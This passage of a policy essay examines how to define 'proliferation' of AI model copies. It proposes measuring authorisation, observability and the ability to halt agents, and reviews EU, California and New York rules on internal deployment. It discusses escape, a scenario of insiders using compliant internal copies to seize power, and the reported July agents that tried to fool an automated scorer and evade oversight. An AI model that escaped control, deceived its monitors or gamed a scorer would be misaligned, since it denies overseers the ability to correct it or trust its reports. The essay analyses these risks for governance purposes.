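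100 × 2¹⁰ ≈ 100,000 copies.

Escape is also a definite event, so a company can watch for it and a law can prohibit it. Growth is common and not alarming in itself. If every purchase of chips counted as proliferation, all AI companies would be proliferating constantly, and people would soon stop treating the word as a warning.

But this argument holds only if somebody uses the off switch while it still works. A company may not notice a problem in time, or may depend on its copies too heavily to halt them. If "proliferation" meant only escape, the term would cover a weak model spreading across household devices but not a far more capable population that had quietly taken over its developer's research.

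People who would define "proliferation" by the number of copies as well as by escape can point out that most of the capacity for harm is inside companies. By the earlier estimates, a thief with 64 H100s could run at most about 320 copies of a model that costs four times as much to run as Kimi K2.6, while Anthropic could have run about 300,000 copies of the same model on 5% of its chips. An alarm triggered only by escape would go off for the thief's 320 copies but not for Anthropic's 300,000, even if Anthropic's copies also worked faster and had access to the code that trains their successors.

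Other industries already limit quantities before a product goes on sale. Stix and colleagues describe how an American manufacturer that wants to test a new chemical on a limited market must first show the Environmental Protection Agency that the chemical poses no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer must then stay within the limits it gave the agency on the quantity of the chemical and the number of people exposed. A regulator could similarly license a company to run a certain number of copies internally.

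However, the number of copies is a poor guide to danger. A company that doubles its customers may double its copies, but most of the new ones will answer unrelated questions for different people. A thousand agents that can change training code probably deserve more attention than 100,000 that sort invoices. A limit on copies would also be hard to define. Kwon and Casper discuss limiting the total computing power a company can use for internal inference before it has to meet safety requirements. They expect this to be harder to game than a test based on the company's own descriptions, but note that it may not track risk directly. It also would not closely track the number of copies, since the computing power that 30,000 agents need can vary nearly fiftyfold with the model and the length of their contexts.

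A company or regulator could also drop the word "proliferation" and measure authorisation, observability and the power to stop agents. To measure authorisation, it could check how many agents in a random sample are doing something a named person asked for. For observability, it could stage misbehaviour and record how much of it people notice, and how quickly. For the power to stop agents, it could time drills that halt real work. Measuring the three separately would help show what to fix. In July 2026, for instance, OpenAI's main failures were in authorisation and observability.

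A company could score the same on these measures with 100 unobserved agents as with 100,000, so it would also have to report the number of copies and their speed. The company would produce most of the figures itself, so outsiders would need a way to check them. Even so, this approach handles the five cases best, because each case differs from the others in at least one measure. "Proliferation" would still be a useful word for the spread of weights to new holders, which is close to its most familiar meaning in nuclear policy.

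### Whose control counts

All three measures depend on who does the authorising, observing and stopping. Stix and colleagues imagine an executive and a few trusted researchers who have unrestricted access to their company's next model. The group might plan to seize power from the start, or begin with harmless uses and gradually go further. It could use the copies to persuade the public, exploit people's psychological weaknesses and plan elaborate schemes. In the extreme case, the group could overthrow an elected government.

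Every copy in this scenario has permission to do what it does, and the executive can observe it and switch it off. No weights have left the company. The population would pass every test in the table, yet the company's board, its other employees and the public would have no control over it.

A plot on this scale would normally need the help of many people, and any of them could refuse or talk. Suppose each participant has a 1% chance of exposing the plan, independently of the others. With 1,000 participants, the chance that it stays secret is

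0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004,

or about 1 in 23,000. With five participants and a workforce of copies, it is 0.99⁵, or about 95%. Real people's decisions to talk are not independent, but the difference is large enough that this hardly matters.

The calculation leaves out the copies, which might also refuse. Developers train their public models to refuse harmful requests, and a few of the July agents refused to join the attack. But Kwon and Casper note that companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, designed to comply with any request. And a copy's refusal would make little difference if only the plotters could read it.

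The scenario is speculative, and it requires models much better at persuasion, strategy and hacking than most experts in those fields. The company would also depend on chip suppliers, cloud providers and the police not intervening. Stix and colleagues reply that these outsiders might see nothing unusual, because the company could improve its models through software alone, without buying noticeably more hardware. In their example, algorithms normally become 3 times as efficient each year, and AI researchers raise this to 9 times, which is two years' usual progress in one. This makes secrecy more plausible, but does not show that the models would become capable enough for a coup.

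Protecting the weights can make this problem worse, because limiting a powerful model to fewer people reduces the number who can steal it but gives each of them more power. A company concerned only with escape would have good reason to keep the group small. To guard against the executive as well, it needs someone outside the group who can see what the copies are doing and stop them without the group's consent. Stix and colleagues' proposals include sharing information about internal systems with selected government agencies, which would put some of that oversight outside the company.

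### What the law covers when a model is never released

Many AI rules apply when a developer sells or publishes a model, so they cover its spread to new users. Whether they also cover a population of copies inside the company depends on their wording. Kwon and Casper compared the European Union's AI Act and its Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The table shows those laws as of early December 2026.

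| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force? | Yes, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Yes, since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Does it cover a model that is never released? | Disputed | Yes | Yes, if the company develops, deploys or operates it at least partly in New York |
| Safety framework | Yes, if the Act covers the model | Yes, including risks from internal use | Yes, including risks from internal use |
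| Regular reports on internal use | None at fixed intervals | Confidential summary every quarter | Confidential summary every quarter |
| Incident reports | Serious incidents at any stage of a model's life | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Detailed report on each model | When the model goes on the market | When others get access to it | When others get access to it |

The European dispute is over how to read a few phrases in the AI Act. The Act applies to companies that put an AI system into service, which it defines to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, argues that this can reasonably cover a developer's internal systems. The duties for general-purpose models, however, begin when a company places a model on the market. Recital 97, an explanatory passage in the Act, treats a model as on the market once its developer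 builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper think this would cover most internal models, since companies connect them to tools and infrastructure before using them.

The law firm Weil reads the same recital as generally exempting models that a company uses only internally. The exemption applies only if the model is not essential to providing a product or service and does not affect individuals' rights. Freshfields, another law firm, reports that the European Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include some use in internal processes. A company whose agents write most of the code for its products would struggle to call them inessential. It would have a better argument for exempting an experimental model that it never meant to sell, like the one behind most of the July attack. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, uses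 that incident to warn companies against assuming that such models are out of scope. A company that runs its copies only in America could also argue that it does not use them "in the Union".

The Commission now has the power to test such arguments. Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) that it can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But the Commission still has to know that a problem exists. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the July attack from a company blog post, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Yicai,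 2026).

The two American laws are clearer. Both define deployment as giving a third party access to a model, but they add separate duties for internal use. Large developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model will get around its oversight. They must also review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively". Thirty thousand agents would surely qualify, but it is less clear whether 50 agents that help train the next model would.

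New York will also require large developers to register. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (Public.Law), this requirement covers developing or operating a model as well as deploying it. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration is already open and the state has set up a team to enforce the law. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company that planned to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026 would spend $3 million on it about every half hour.

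Outsiders will see little of what companies report. According to a California Assembly analysis (2025), legislators removed the assessments of internal use from SB 53's public disclosure requirements, so the state receives only confidential summaries. Kwon and Casper point out that neither state can independently check such summaries. They also worry that companies decide for themselves which changes between reports are important enough to disclose. If a population grew fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending on compute has, it would grow 41% between summaries. Neither state's law ties any duty to the number of copies. The EU's Code comes closer, since it lists more inference compute and access to more tools as possible reasons to update a model report, but it is unclear whether running more copies alone would count.

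The duty to report incidents also leaves gaps. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), theft of weights or loss of control counts as a critical safety incident in New York if it results in death or injury. A thief who quietly ran a stolen model might therefore never trigger a report. The accounting firm KPMG also lists models that use deception to subvert their developer's controls, which could cover a rogue deployment that hid from its monitors. It is less clear that this would cover the July agents, which injured nobody and were mainly trying to fool an automated scorer.

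New York's law also partly specifies whose control counts. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" and contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Copies that helped an executive seize power would be obeying their developer, so this part of the definition would not apply, though the parts on weapons or cyberattacks might. The only warning could come from an employee who spoke out. Kwon and Casper found that SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose job is to deal with critical safety risks, but the RAISE Act has no equivalent.

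The choice of meaning would affect what legislators did next. If they were worried mainly about escape, they would require companies to strengthen security for weights and report every theft, whether or not anyone was hurt. If they were worried about the number of copies, they would limit internal computing power. To protect authorisation, observation and the power to stop, they could use two options that Kwon and Casper discuss: continuous records of how internal systems change and regular access for inspectors. American nuclear plants already have government inspectors on site.

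Congress could also remove existing protections. A federal bill introduced in September 2025 would require developers to hand over code and weights on request, but its ban on deploying models that break the rules covers only models that leave the developer's custody. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a later draft that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. If Congress passed that draft without rules for internal use, the duties that California and New York impose could disappear, and a company might then have to answer to the federal government only when it released a model.
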